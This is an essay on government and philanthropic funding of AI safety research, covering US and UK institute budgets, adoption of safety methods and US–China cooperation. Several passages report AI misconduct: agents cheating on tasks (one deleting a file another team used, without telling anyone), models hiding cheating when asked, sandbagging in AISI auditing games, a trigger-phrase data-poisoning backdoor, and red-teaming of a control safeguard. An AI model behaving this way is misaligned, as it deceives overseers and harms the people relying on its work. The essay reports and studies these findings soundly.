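NIST is operating under a temporary law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally keep spending near the previous year's level and prevent agencies from starting new programmes. Over the 72 days from the start of the fiscal year to 11 December, the centre would receive about $2.0 million at a rate of $10 million a year, compared with $5.5 million at the requested $28 million. It also can't safely offer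 permanent jobs that depend on money it may never receive. If Congress doesn't pass the full bill or another extension by the deadline, much of NIST's work will stop.

### Britain's institute

Britain's AISI has an annual budget of around $80 million (£60 million), according to ABC News, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The £120 million that the British government allotted to AISI in October 2026 would cover about two years at that rate.

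This matters most for staff. If an experienced researcher costs an institute $400,000 a year, including overheads, then $10 million pays for 25 researchers and no computing, while $80 million pays for 100 researchers and $40 million of computing. In an earlier example, testing a single AI agent for one kind of one-in-a-million failure cost $3 million, nearly a third of CAISSI's budget.

AISI's own researchers also did much of the selection for the Alignment Project. A ministry without such specialists would have had to rely on outside academics, many of whom would have wanted to apply for funding themselves.

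Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help make weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's work on everyday harms, but the institute remained interested in alignment and launched the Alignment Project five months later.

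In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its smaller AI safety institute. That is C$10 million a year, less than CAISSI receives, but it let the institute plan beyond the next budget.

### The Genesis Mission

The American government spends far more on using AI than on making it safe. In November 2025 it announced the Genesis Mission to apply AI to scientific research and strengthen American dominance in AI. In July 2026 Kratsios told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion promoting AI in science. Kovac reports that the money will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities.

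| Money | Amount | As a share of $5 billion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | 0.2% | Congress approved it |
| CAISSI, under Obernolte's bill | $20 million a year | 0.4% | A House committee advanced it |
| CAISSI, requested for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | 0.6% | Congress has not decided |
| AISI, annual budget | About $80 million | 1.6% | In place |
| CAISSI, under Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | 2% | He withdrew it |

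The table doesn't measure the balance between safety and capability research. The Genesis money may cover several years, and telescopes, laboratories and supercomputers cost more than testers. Much of the money will also help scientists use existing AI rather than build a more powerful frontier model. But a serious safety budget would be small compared with a programme the government already wants. One per cent of $5 billion would fund CAISI at its 2026 level for five years.

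The $5 billion will come from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it is not simply an addition to science spending. Overall federal funding for research is due to fall in 2027. The administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by 55%, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and to concentrate what remained on AI, quantum technology and the Genesis Mission. The White House's October fact sheet, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), is hard to reconcile with that request.

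Congress is unlikely to agree to such a deep cut. The Senate's bill gives the NSF $8.83 billion and the House's gives it $7 billion, which is still a 20% cut. If the NSF also has to protect its contribution to Genesis under the House's bill, its other programmes will lose more than 20%. Those programmes include much of the university mathematics and computer science that supplies people and ideas to safety research. A government could therefore increase CAISI's budget by $17 million and still reduce the total amount of useful safety work.

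NIST joined the mission in August 2026 and is running two of its efforts through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Factories and power grids are good places to study how AI systems fail, so a small part of the mission's money could pay for independent tests of the systems it introduces. Unlike a new safety programme, this would need no separate political campaign, because officials in charge of a power grid already want to know whether its software works.

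### Security or safety

Calling the work "security" may help an institute survive. The administration that removed "safety" from the American centre's name later asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget, and Britain also gave its renamed institute more money. These two cases are weak evidence, because AI systems also became more capable and more dangerous over the same period, which would have strengthened the case for testing whatever the institutes were called.

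However, officials with a security mandate usually look for an enemy, such as a hacker or a terrorist, while a misaligned model can do harm that nobody intended. The Hugging Face break-in would interest officials concerned with either problem. A model that subtly misleads the engineers who train it may attract no attention from an office that looks for attacks, even though it could lead to something worse than a break-in. AISI has dealt with this by interpreting its mandate broadly, but a new minister could interpret it narrowly. Congress could avoid the problem by listing loss of control over AI among the centre's duties in Obernolte's bill.

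Security work is also more likely to stay secret. There are good reasons to hide an unrepaired flaw in a power station or instructions for making a weapon. But a method for detecting hidden goals in AI systems is most valuable if every developer can use it, so an institute that classifies everything by default would lose much of the advantage of funding safety research that could help whoever builds AGI first.

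### Testing or research

Government crash tests for cars are a useful comparison. The US road safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Drivers can then compare cars, and manufacturers know what they have to achieve.

AI testing is harder than car crash testing, since no test measures every way a model can do harm, and a new model soon replaces the one that passed. But publishing the results matters just as much. If CAISSI tells only the White House and the developer what it found, customers and other researchers won't know about any faults or whether the developer fixed them.

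Research usually stays useful for longer than a report on one model, which might be obsolete within months. A better way to measure deception, for example, could work for many generations of models. Universities can do research too, but most lack access to unreleased models and staff who can see secret information about weapons. A government institute has both, so it should do the research that needs them and pay others to do the rest.

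This is roughly what AISI does, and it costs tens of millions of pounds a year. With $10 million, CAISSI has to choose between testing for the government's immediate needs and longer-term research. Testing will almost always come first, because officials want an answer before a model's release, while nobody is waiting for a better test that might be ready in two years. Reserving a minimum share of the budget for research, perhaps a quarter, would protect the longer-term work. A quarter of a $28 million budget would be $7 million, or roughly what DARPA would spend on five AI Forge projects if each received the maximum allowed under the first call.

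### How close to ministers

An institute close to the head of government can influence decisions about releasing models because its warnings reach people who can act on them. Reuters notes that CAISSI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. But people will trust an institute's findings less if they suspect that politicians chose which ones to publish, and a company with a safe model will then gain little from having it certified.

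Separating advice from publication would ease the conflict. The centre's staff could brief the White House at any time, while NIST published every test report within, say, 90 days, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Congress could write the deadline into the authorising law. Officials could still delay or water down a report, but they would have to break a rule, and Congress would know when to ask questions.

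However, the law offers less protection than it seems to. Members of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, have six-year terms by law, but the administration dismissed the entire board. The Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that the Senate's draft expresses alarm about the dismissals. A fixed term for CAISSI's director would make dismissal more embarrassing and perhaps open to legal challenge, but not impossible.

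### Programmes that last and programmes that vanish

Karnofsky worries that government programmes are hard to end, and NIST's own budget provides good evidence of this. The administration requested no money in fiscal 2027 for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers and receives $175 million a year, but the House restored the full amount. The Senate likewise rejected a plan to abolish the NSF's directorate for social science. If a safety programme proved this hard to end, the government might still be paying for a failed approach in 2040.

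Yet public safety programmes have mostly had the opposite problem. The Alignment Project's promised second round disappeared within six months, and CAISSI lost two directors and its public reports in one year without any cut to its appropriation. Losses like CAISSI's are easy to overlook because an institute can keep its budget and building long after it has stopped doing the work that justified them. An institute can therefore be both hard to close and unreliable.

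Local support probably explains much of the difference. The manufacturing programme has centres in every state, so most legislators know someone who would lose if it were abolished. CAISSI has a small staff and almost no local beneficiaries. The fiscal 2026 budget shows how much local support can matter. Congress refused the administration's proposal to cut NIST's research and standards work by $150 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Research funding rose by $392 million on paper, but $405 million of the total was for projects chosen by members of Congress, so the laboratories' own budget fell by $13 million. Including construction, members' projects received $663 million, or 66 times CAISSI's maximum funding.

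A safety programme could build similar support by spreading grants across many universities. But it would then be harder to end if it failed, and legislators would want money for their own universities whatever the quality of the proposals.

Multi-year money is a more modest protection. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill gives the government's trade promotion agency $590 million, of which $102 million remains available until September 2028, a year after the rest expires (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The longer deadline lets an agency hire carefully instead of rushing to spend the money before the fiscal year ends. But it does not guarantee another appropriation, and a later Congress can take back any money the agency has not yet committed.

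If a programme has a 20% chance of losing its funding each year, it has only a 33% chance of lasting five years. Reducing the annual risk to 5% raises this to 77%. That difference would matter to a researcher deciding whether to leave a secure job to join, or a student choosing a PhD subject.

Governments can limit the cost of such a promise by guaranteeing the total budget without fixing the research topics. Congress might give CAISI $28 million a year for five years, commission an outside review in the third, and let the centre's staff change the research whenever the evidence changed. If the review found that the centre was doing nothing useful, Congress could cancel the last two years and save $56 million. The reviewers would need access to unpublished tests, because if the centre had stopped reporting its results, they might otherwise be unable to tell whether it was working well.

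## Whether the results reach the developer in the lead

A safety programme can keep its staff and budget for ten years and still reduce no risk if no frontier developer uses its findings. In the value formula, *a* is the chance that a developer adopts the research if it builds AGI first. A result usually has to pass through four stages: researchers publish it, somebody turns it into a working tool, somebody tests the tool on a frontier model, and a developer uses it in training or deployment.

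If half of all results pass each stage, only one in 16 is used. A funder who got every result published but changed nothing else would raise this to one in eight. The earlier illustration set a at 0.9 for the leading developer, which would require about 97% of results to pass each stage. That looks optimistic for most university research.

### From paper to product

Suppose a university team finds a way to detect hidden goals in AI models. Secrecy can stop the work at the first stage, because the university may want a patent or the sponsor may classify the findings. Secrecy about evaluation standards can also get in the way, because outside researchers can't design a test to fit a standard they haven't seen. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but chose not to release it.

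At the second stage the main obstacle is cost. Code from a research paper often works with one model on one team's computers, and most grants don't pay for the engineers needed to make it dependable. Even after release, the code may find few users. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Hugging Face, where 1% of the models account for 99% of the downloads. Developers there gather around a new model and soon leave for the next one, and most of the maintenance work goes into improving performance. These findings concern models, not safety tools, but a tool that works only with last year's model will probably lose its users in the same way.

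Next, the team needs a frontier model to test. According to GovSignals, AI Forge offers access through the cloud in its first cycle, and teams estimate how many computing or model credits they need. But credits may not let anyone look inside a closed model, and a tool for finding hidden goals might need that access.

The tool may then fit badly. It might work on a small model but fail on a large one, or slow the product down. If a safety check adds 5% to the cost of answering each question, a developer that spends $10 billion a year answering questions would pay another $500 million a year. A developer would much more readily accept a change to training that costs $1 million once.

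Developers may not use even a cheap tool that works, because no rule requires them to. AI Forge teams must demonstrate their results to the programme's council, but the companies can watch the demonstrations without acting on them. DARPA hypothesises that "pre-competitive" research, done before companies have rival products to protect, can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Adoption by agencies is the more promising route, because a defence ministry that buys AI systems can write a safety method into its contracts, and the supplier may find it easier to use the method in all its models than in one.

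In its consultation, DARPA asked universities for evidence that their earlier research had been put to use, for example through licences or a permanent military programme. It also asked about partners with the engineers to run experiments at frontier scale.

### A method that spread and one that did not

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method that spread across companies. Linåker and colleagues describe it, or constitutional AI, as a typical part of preparing a raw language model for release. No government required these methods, but they were public and affordable, and they made products better.

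That last reason should worry a public funder, because the results that companies adopt most readily may be the ones they would have paid for anyway, and the ones most likely to speed up capabilities. Wide adoption also doesn't mean that a method solved the problem. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained this way remain vulnerable to jailbreaks.

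Formal verification, mathematically proving that a system meets a specification, has not spread to frontier models. Its methods are public, and programmers have used them on ordinary software for decades. But Bucknall and colleagues consider the versions for machine learning severely underdeveloped, and inadequate for language models or for complex agents that deal with people. No licence or publication rule would solve this, because the methods are poorly suited to these systems. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme tries to avoid the problem by working in narrow settings.

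AISI, a public institute, had a more modest success with Inspect, a software package it wrote for running evaluations. An international network of government AI institutes used Inspect in a joint trial, along with Moonshot, a similar package written by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Neither package contains anything secret, and the institutes needed such software immediately. However, these institutes test models and do not develop the ones that need to become safer.

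Three cases are too few to establish a success rate for public research, especially since companies did much of the work on human feedback. But they suggest that how useful the research is to the adopter matters more than openness alone.

### Why cheating rates do not measure adoption

Another way to look for adoption is to compare how models behave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,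 and finished without telling anyone.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
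| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The table doesn't establish that some developers use the known remedies for reward hacking and others ignore them, because it records the models' behaviour and not their training.

Google has models near both ends of the range, and it presumably knows its own methods. It may have found a remedy between one model and the next, or left it out of a cheaper product to save money. The training tasks could also account for much of the difference. NIST says developers have to design these tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking. Two companies could use the same published remedy and still get very different models if one company's tasks were easier to exploit.

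Results also depend on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five frontier models a set of cyber tasks in July, and that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. Google's newest models were among the best on a different Gray Swan test, which measures whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. A developer that neglected safety in general would probably do badly on both tests.

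The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly luck. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to luck. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers.

To measure adoption, a funder would need to know which methods each developer used. It could require developers to disclose this in exchange for access to publicly funded tools, but not if the tools were released under an open licence. It could also pay researchers to apply one method to a copy of an open model, then run the test on both that copy and an unmodified one. The difference in their results would show the method's effect. The funder could then use a tracker to check whether models that lack the method also have the problem it fixes.

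### Publication rules and licences

A funder has the most influence over publication because it can set the rules in the grant. It might require grantees to publish the paper, code and data within three months of a project's end, and withhold the last payment until they do.

A permissive licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets a closed developer build a safety tool's code into a product without publishing the product's source code. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' relevant patents. Some other open licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms, and a frontier developer would probably avoid those. A funder who wants the leader to use a safety tool should therefore choose a permissive licence, even if the leader then contributes nothing back.

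AI Forge mostly follows this approach. According to GovSignals, AI Forge encourages Apache 2.0 and allows equally permissive licences with government approval. Teams must also disclose any earlier intellectual property their work depends on, which is sensible because a free tool that needs somebody's patented component isn't really free. DARPA told universities not to reply to its consultation if they couldn't accept shared intellectual property.

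DARPA promised to share results "among AI Forge forum participants" and preferred open licences. The participants are American universities, frontier companies and government bodies. In the value illustration, giving the research to developers A and B but not C lowers its value by about 11%, or about 26% if C has caught up, a loss that an open licence avoids.

The programme's military purpose makes further restrictions possible. Its first cycle was for fundamental research, but DARPA also asked universities whether they could handle controlled information and classified projects. The government sponsors include US Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies' research arm, and both may want to keep some findings about rivals' systems to themselves.

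Some findings need to be published with care, and a funder could adapt a long-standing custom among software security researchers. A team that discovers how to get round the safeguards of several models would first tell the affected developers and give them, say, 90 days to respond. It would then publish the weakness and the remedy, but leave out the prompts that an attacker could copy.

Deciding whom to warn is the hard part. If the team warns only American companies, people who use Chinese models stay exposed for longer. A warning to every developer is more likely to leak. The maker of an open model can publish a repaired version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Whichever developers are warned, publication should be the default, and a named official should have to justify each delay in writing, because a 90-day delay can easily become permanent.

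### The Singapore Consensus

Publication makes a result available to rival countries, but their developers may not trust it or find it relevant. An agreed research agenda could help with both problems. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss one, and *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the outcome.

The planning committee drew members from Berkeley, MIT, the Canadian institute Mila, Tsinghua University in Beijing and Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. The committee wrote a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and of government AI institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Researchers at Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence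 contributed from China. All took part as individuals, so the document commits no company or government to anything.

Song and colleagues sort technical safety research into three areas:

- risk assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is, and includes secure ways for outsiders to audit a model;
- development, which covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it meets the specification;
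- control, which means monitoring systems after release, intervening when they go wrong, and preparing society to cope.

The document also proposes "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because a crash hurts the whole industry. Song and colleagues think the same could apply to some verification methods, risk-management standards and evaluations. Their first specific example is risk thresholds, such as a level of hacking ability at which a developer should stop and add protections.

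The comparison with aircraft makers has a weakness. Airlines can see which manufacturer's planes crash, and regulators can ground those planes. In a race to AGI, a developer may gain more from a short lead than it loses from its share of the industry's bad reputation. The idea works best for findings that give no developer a lead, and someone has to identify those findings.

The list of contributors also includes nobody from the American government's testing centre, or from DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers. Most of the people who would have to use the research in China's leading commercial models were therefore absent.

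### What rivals could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of safety research rival states could do together without undue danger. They ask four questions about each:

- Could the work advance the most capable AI systems in general?
- Could it help the rival catch up or get ahead?
- Could it expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid?
- Could it give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system)?

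They applied the questions to four areas and judged the first two in the table easier to share than the last two.

| Area | What the rivals might do together | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find ways to check claims, such as how much computing a training run used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's chips and security, and a partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
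| Protocols | Agree on procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident | Governments could bend the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Share computers and software for safety experiments | A partner could use the same equipment to build more powerful or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Develop tests of what models can do and how they behave | Tests could reveal secrets, or techniques that make models perform better |

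Verification is a good area for rivals to cooperate on because checking a claim rarely improves the model. For example, nobody learns how to train a better system from a tool that confirms how many chips a company used. The rivals could also limit what inspectors see. Bucknall and colleagues compare such limits to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. Developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws would make a backdoor harder to hide.

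Evaluations are riskier because testers try to draw out the best a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into products. A test of weapons knowledge also gives a hostile state a score to aim for. Other evaluations, such as tests for false or biased statements, are fairly harmless to share. This explains how Song and colleagues could list some evaluations among areas of mutual interest even though they cite the same research team, which ranks evaluations among the harder areas.

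One-sided sharing has an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even as the two countries continued to compete. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

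The ranking is a limited guide to spending because it rests on expert judgement and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of the four areas. Writing down well-known procedures, for example, is safe partly because it adds little knowledge. The ranking also does not separately cover alignment training or interpretability, though a funder can ask the same four questions about them. Training on human feedback would do badly on the first question, while an audit for hidden goals, which researchers could develop on open models, would do better on all four.

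American and Chinese scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. They write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers still have no foreign author. AI became a topic at summits between the two governments only in 2023. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. More recently the two countries agreed to begin discussions on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

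### What comes out of China

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Chinese government spends on AI safety. Public money pays for at least some of the work, since the attendance list for the Singapore meeting includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua, state institutions where some researchers study the subject. The government also encourages companies to make safety commitments. Bucknall and colleagues report that 17 companies were in the first batch to sign a voluntary set from a think tank under China's industry ministry.

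Proposed Chinese export rules could affect whether Chinese findings reach other countries. On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical networks, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

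The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it doesn't cover access to models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese team that publishes a safety method would therefore put it beyond the controls, and foreign researchers could keep testing Chinese models from abroad.

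It is less clear that unpublished work can be shared freely. If a Chinese engineer's undisclosed method for controlling a large group of agents counts as restricted agent technology, the engineer's employer might need a licence before explaining it to a foreign partner. A consultant quoted by China Money Network pointed out that a licence isn't a ban, but expected a registration requirement to apply at once, even to exports already under way. A cautious laboratory may decide not to discuss safety with foreign partners because of the paperwork.

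Officials present the draft as routine management that targets no particular country. The public had until 15 November to comment, so the details may change. For a foreign funder, the practical lesson is to pay for joint work that both sides agree in advance to publish.

### A jointly funded laboratory

The most ambitious proposal is for rival states to share a laboratory or a computing cluster. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a cluster modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or the International Space Station. Partners who ran experiments together would have more reason to believe the results. They could also test verification tools on the cluster, for example by using them to prove to each partner what the others' programs were doing.

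BigScience, the project that built the open language model BLOOM, is a smaller precedent. Linåker and colleagues report that it brought together over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and used a supercomputer subsidised by the French state. It didn't need a treaty, but the contributors meant to give everything away, so the project didn't have to protect secrets from any of them.

The usual objection to cooperation is that it would leak capabilities or sensitive knowledge. The strength of this objection depends on how much it matters who wins. Suppose a joint laboratory doubled developer C's chance of adopting the research in the value illustration, from 0.4 to 0.8. This would raise the value of the research by 0.0016. Suppose the laboratory also leaked know-how that shifted some of the probability of winning from A to C. If the world is better by 0.5 when A wins than when C wins, a shift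 of about a third of a percentage point would cancel the gain. If it is better by only 0.05, the shift would have to exceed about three percentage points for the laboratory to do more harm than good.

Someone who strongly prefers one winner should therefore want tight limits, such as using only open models and keeping records of every job on the cluster. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a rival's progress towards a dangerous capability would be easier to spot on shared machines, making a secret advantage less likely. This is reasonable for work done on the machines, but it doesn't cover what visiting researchers learn and take home.

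Delay may be a bigger problem than leaks. ITER, the international project to build a fusion reactor, is nine years behind schedule, and private start-ups may overtake it. A safety laboratory delayed that long could easily open after AGI had already been built.

Governments can get part of the benefit sooner by paying their own researchers to work on the same problems, share test software and publish results immediately. Joint teams would still be worthwhile for verification tools, since neither side is likely to trust a tool that the other built alone. A few such teams could start with small grants and open models, without waiting for an agreement on where to put a building.

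## What the money has bought and what limits it

AISI's work on AI control is the clearest case of publicly funded safety research getting ahead of the developers. When the work began, no developer had protections of this kind in place, so one AISI team built a simulated safeguard around a model and another tried to get past it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed asynchronous monitors, which review an AI agent's actions soon after it takes them instead of approving each one in advance. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, gives this history in *Reflections on AISI*.

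The order of events doesn't prove that AISI's work led to the monitors. Companies that sell coding agents have their own reasons to monitor them, and an OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, describes monitoring the company's coding agent as part of the team's everyday work. Nobody can credit public money with the monitors until a developer explains which findings it used.

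Another AISI team studies whether people can trust tests of AI. Its recent work includes "auditing games for sandbagging", according to UK AISI's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In a game that AISI published in December 2025, a red team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A blue team tried to identify the sandbaggers but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed when a sandbagger convincingly imitated a weaker model. Extra training worked better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Any developer can still use the result by briefly training a model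 on a dangerous task before concluding that the model can't do it.

AISI has also studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the text a model learns from. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models learned from over 20 times as much ordinary text. An attacker may therefore need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data, which would make attacks on large models much easier than they seemed. The experiment tested a fairly harmless behaviour on models far smaller than those at the frontier. Because Anthropic took part, at least one leading developer knew about the problem immediately.

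Some of AISI's work is harder to assess from outside. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* describes finding new weaknesses in developers' safeguards and helping to fix them, but gives no count of the fixes. UK AISI reports that in June 2026 it released part of its evaluation software and a test, in five languages, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's grants. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced awards to two of its researchers, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, in February 2026, and even a one-year project begun then would still be running. The NSF's grants from 2023 and 2024 are old enough to have produced papers, but a list of papers wouldn't show whether any developer had changed how it trains models. The main test for Safeguarded AI is whether the operator of a system such as an electricity grid trusts a gatekeeper enough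 to use it.

### Pay and the departure of AISI's chief scientist

Governments pay safety researchers much less than their competitors do. The table compares advertised salaries, with pounds converted at $1.34.

| Employer | Advertised pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most offers | £65,000 to £145,000 | $87,000 to $194,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment oversight | $250,000 to $445,000, plus shares | The same |
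| Resolution, philosophy of alignment | $236,000 to $930,000 | The same |

Resolution is a new nonprofit in Berkeley, and its pay figures come from its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. AISI also pays a generous pension contribution, worth about £21,600 at the top of its scale. Even including this, its best-paid researchers receive less than Resolution's lowest band. Some of the gap reflects the higher cost of living around San Francisco.

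Britain has already stretched its rules to pay this much. Almost half of the £145,000 salary is a "technical allowance" on top of a normal civil service salary. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, so an extra £100,000 for each would cost at least £10 million a year, or about a sixth of its budget. It could afford that raise for a few senior posts, which are the hardest to fill. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI hires talented junior people much more easily than experienced researchers.

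Irving left in 2026 to move back to the United States for family reasons and called AISI his favourite job so far, so his departure is poor evidence that low pay drives people out. It still hurt AISI, because he founded Resolution with two other members of the alignment team that had run the Alignment Project, and more of the team followed. The other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. The Alignment Project's second round disappeared within months of these departures, but any connection is a guess.

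In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling it the funder's biggest technical safety grant yet. The commitment is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round and twice AISI's annual budget. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

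That condition is sensible, because money can't quickly create experienced researchers. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, and says one of the field's bottlenecks is a shortage of people who could help found new organisations. It admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people as everyone else. It doesn't plan to hire researchers who need a lot of mentoring, which leaves a gap that public grants to universities could fill.

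Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. The companies already employ many of them, so one more adds less there than in a ministry that has very few. He also found that officials abroad often took research more seriously when it came from another government. He still advises AISI and would like it to recruit well, but his argument about diminishing returns is sound, provided that only some of the companies' researchers leave. It suggests a government should compete for a handful of senior people and not try to match the companies' pay for everyone.

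### How long research takes

Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. AISI's Challenge Fund takes about ten weeks from application to decision, and the Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to awards. The table applies each timetable to a process that begins in December 2026, on the assumption that research starts as soon as the money is approved.

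| Timetable | Award | A six-month project ends | A one-year project ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution's grant | January 2027 | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| Challenge Fund | February 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| Alignment Project | July 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |

These dates look late beside recent forecasts. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All its forecasters think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. If they are right, a one-year project on any of the three timetables may well finish too late to help with the first such system.

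The forecasts could easily be wrong. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029, and after such a large change, the forecast could change back. Irving's best guess in mid-2026 was that superintelligence was two to three years away, but he accepted that it could take ten. A funder therefore has to choose between research that helps soon and research that would achieve more if it had time.

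Suppose a quick project is worth 0.6 whenever powerful AI arrives, while a slow one is worth 1 if the AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The slow project is better only if the chance of an early arrival is below 40%. This threshold falls within the AI Futures Project's range, so a reasonable funder could pay for some of each. But uncertainty about timing doesn't justify taking seven months to choose the projects, because a faster decision makes both kinds more valuable.

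Companies also release new models while researchers are still studying the old ones. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model, from 4.5 to 5. At that pace, a one-year study of one model's faults would end about six versions later. A method that a team can rerun on each new release would stay useful longer, so a grant should pay for the reruns.

### What a grant buys in computing

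The Alignment Project's average grant is about £450,000, or $600,000. If a team spends a third of that on computing and rents advanced chips at $3 an hour each, it can use about eight chips for a year. A frontier training run on 100,000 such chips would cost $300,000 an hour, so the entire grant would pay for two hours.

Donated computing helps a good deal. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Nvidia's gift to British research comes to $50 million a year. At the same price, each year's share would rent about 1,900 chips. Divided among 60 projects, it would give each about $830,000 of computing a year, more than the average Alignment Project grant.

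Even Resolution, despite its large budget, plans no large training runs. It will use its computing budget for small and medium experiments and for running existing models to help with research. It also expects the best models to become harder to access, because developers may keep them private for long periods and share them only with outsiders who have strong security. A professor with a £450,000 grant can't spread the cost of that security over many projects, as a large organisation can. AISI already has access to several frontier models before release, so some research may be possible only if outside grantees work with its staff.

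The cost matters less for research that doesn't need a frontier model. Irving described three ways to learn about future systems. The first, which developers mostly use, is to study the newest models, since they are the closest available to future ones. The second is to design a small experiment to reproduce a problem expected in larger systems, and the third is to model those systems mathematically. An ordinary grant can cover the second and third.

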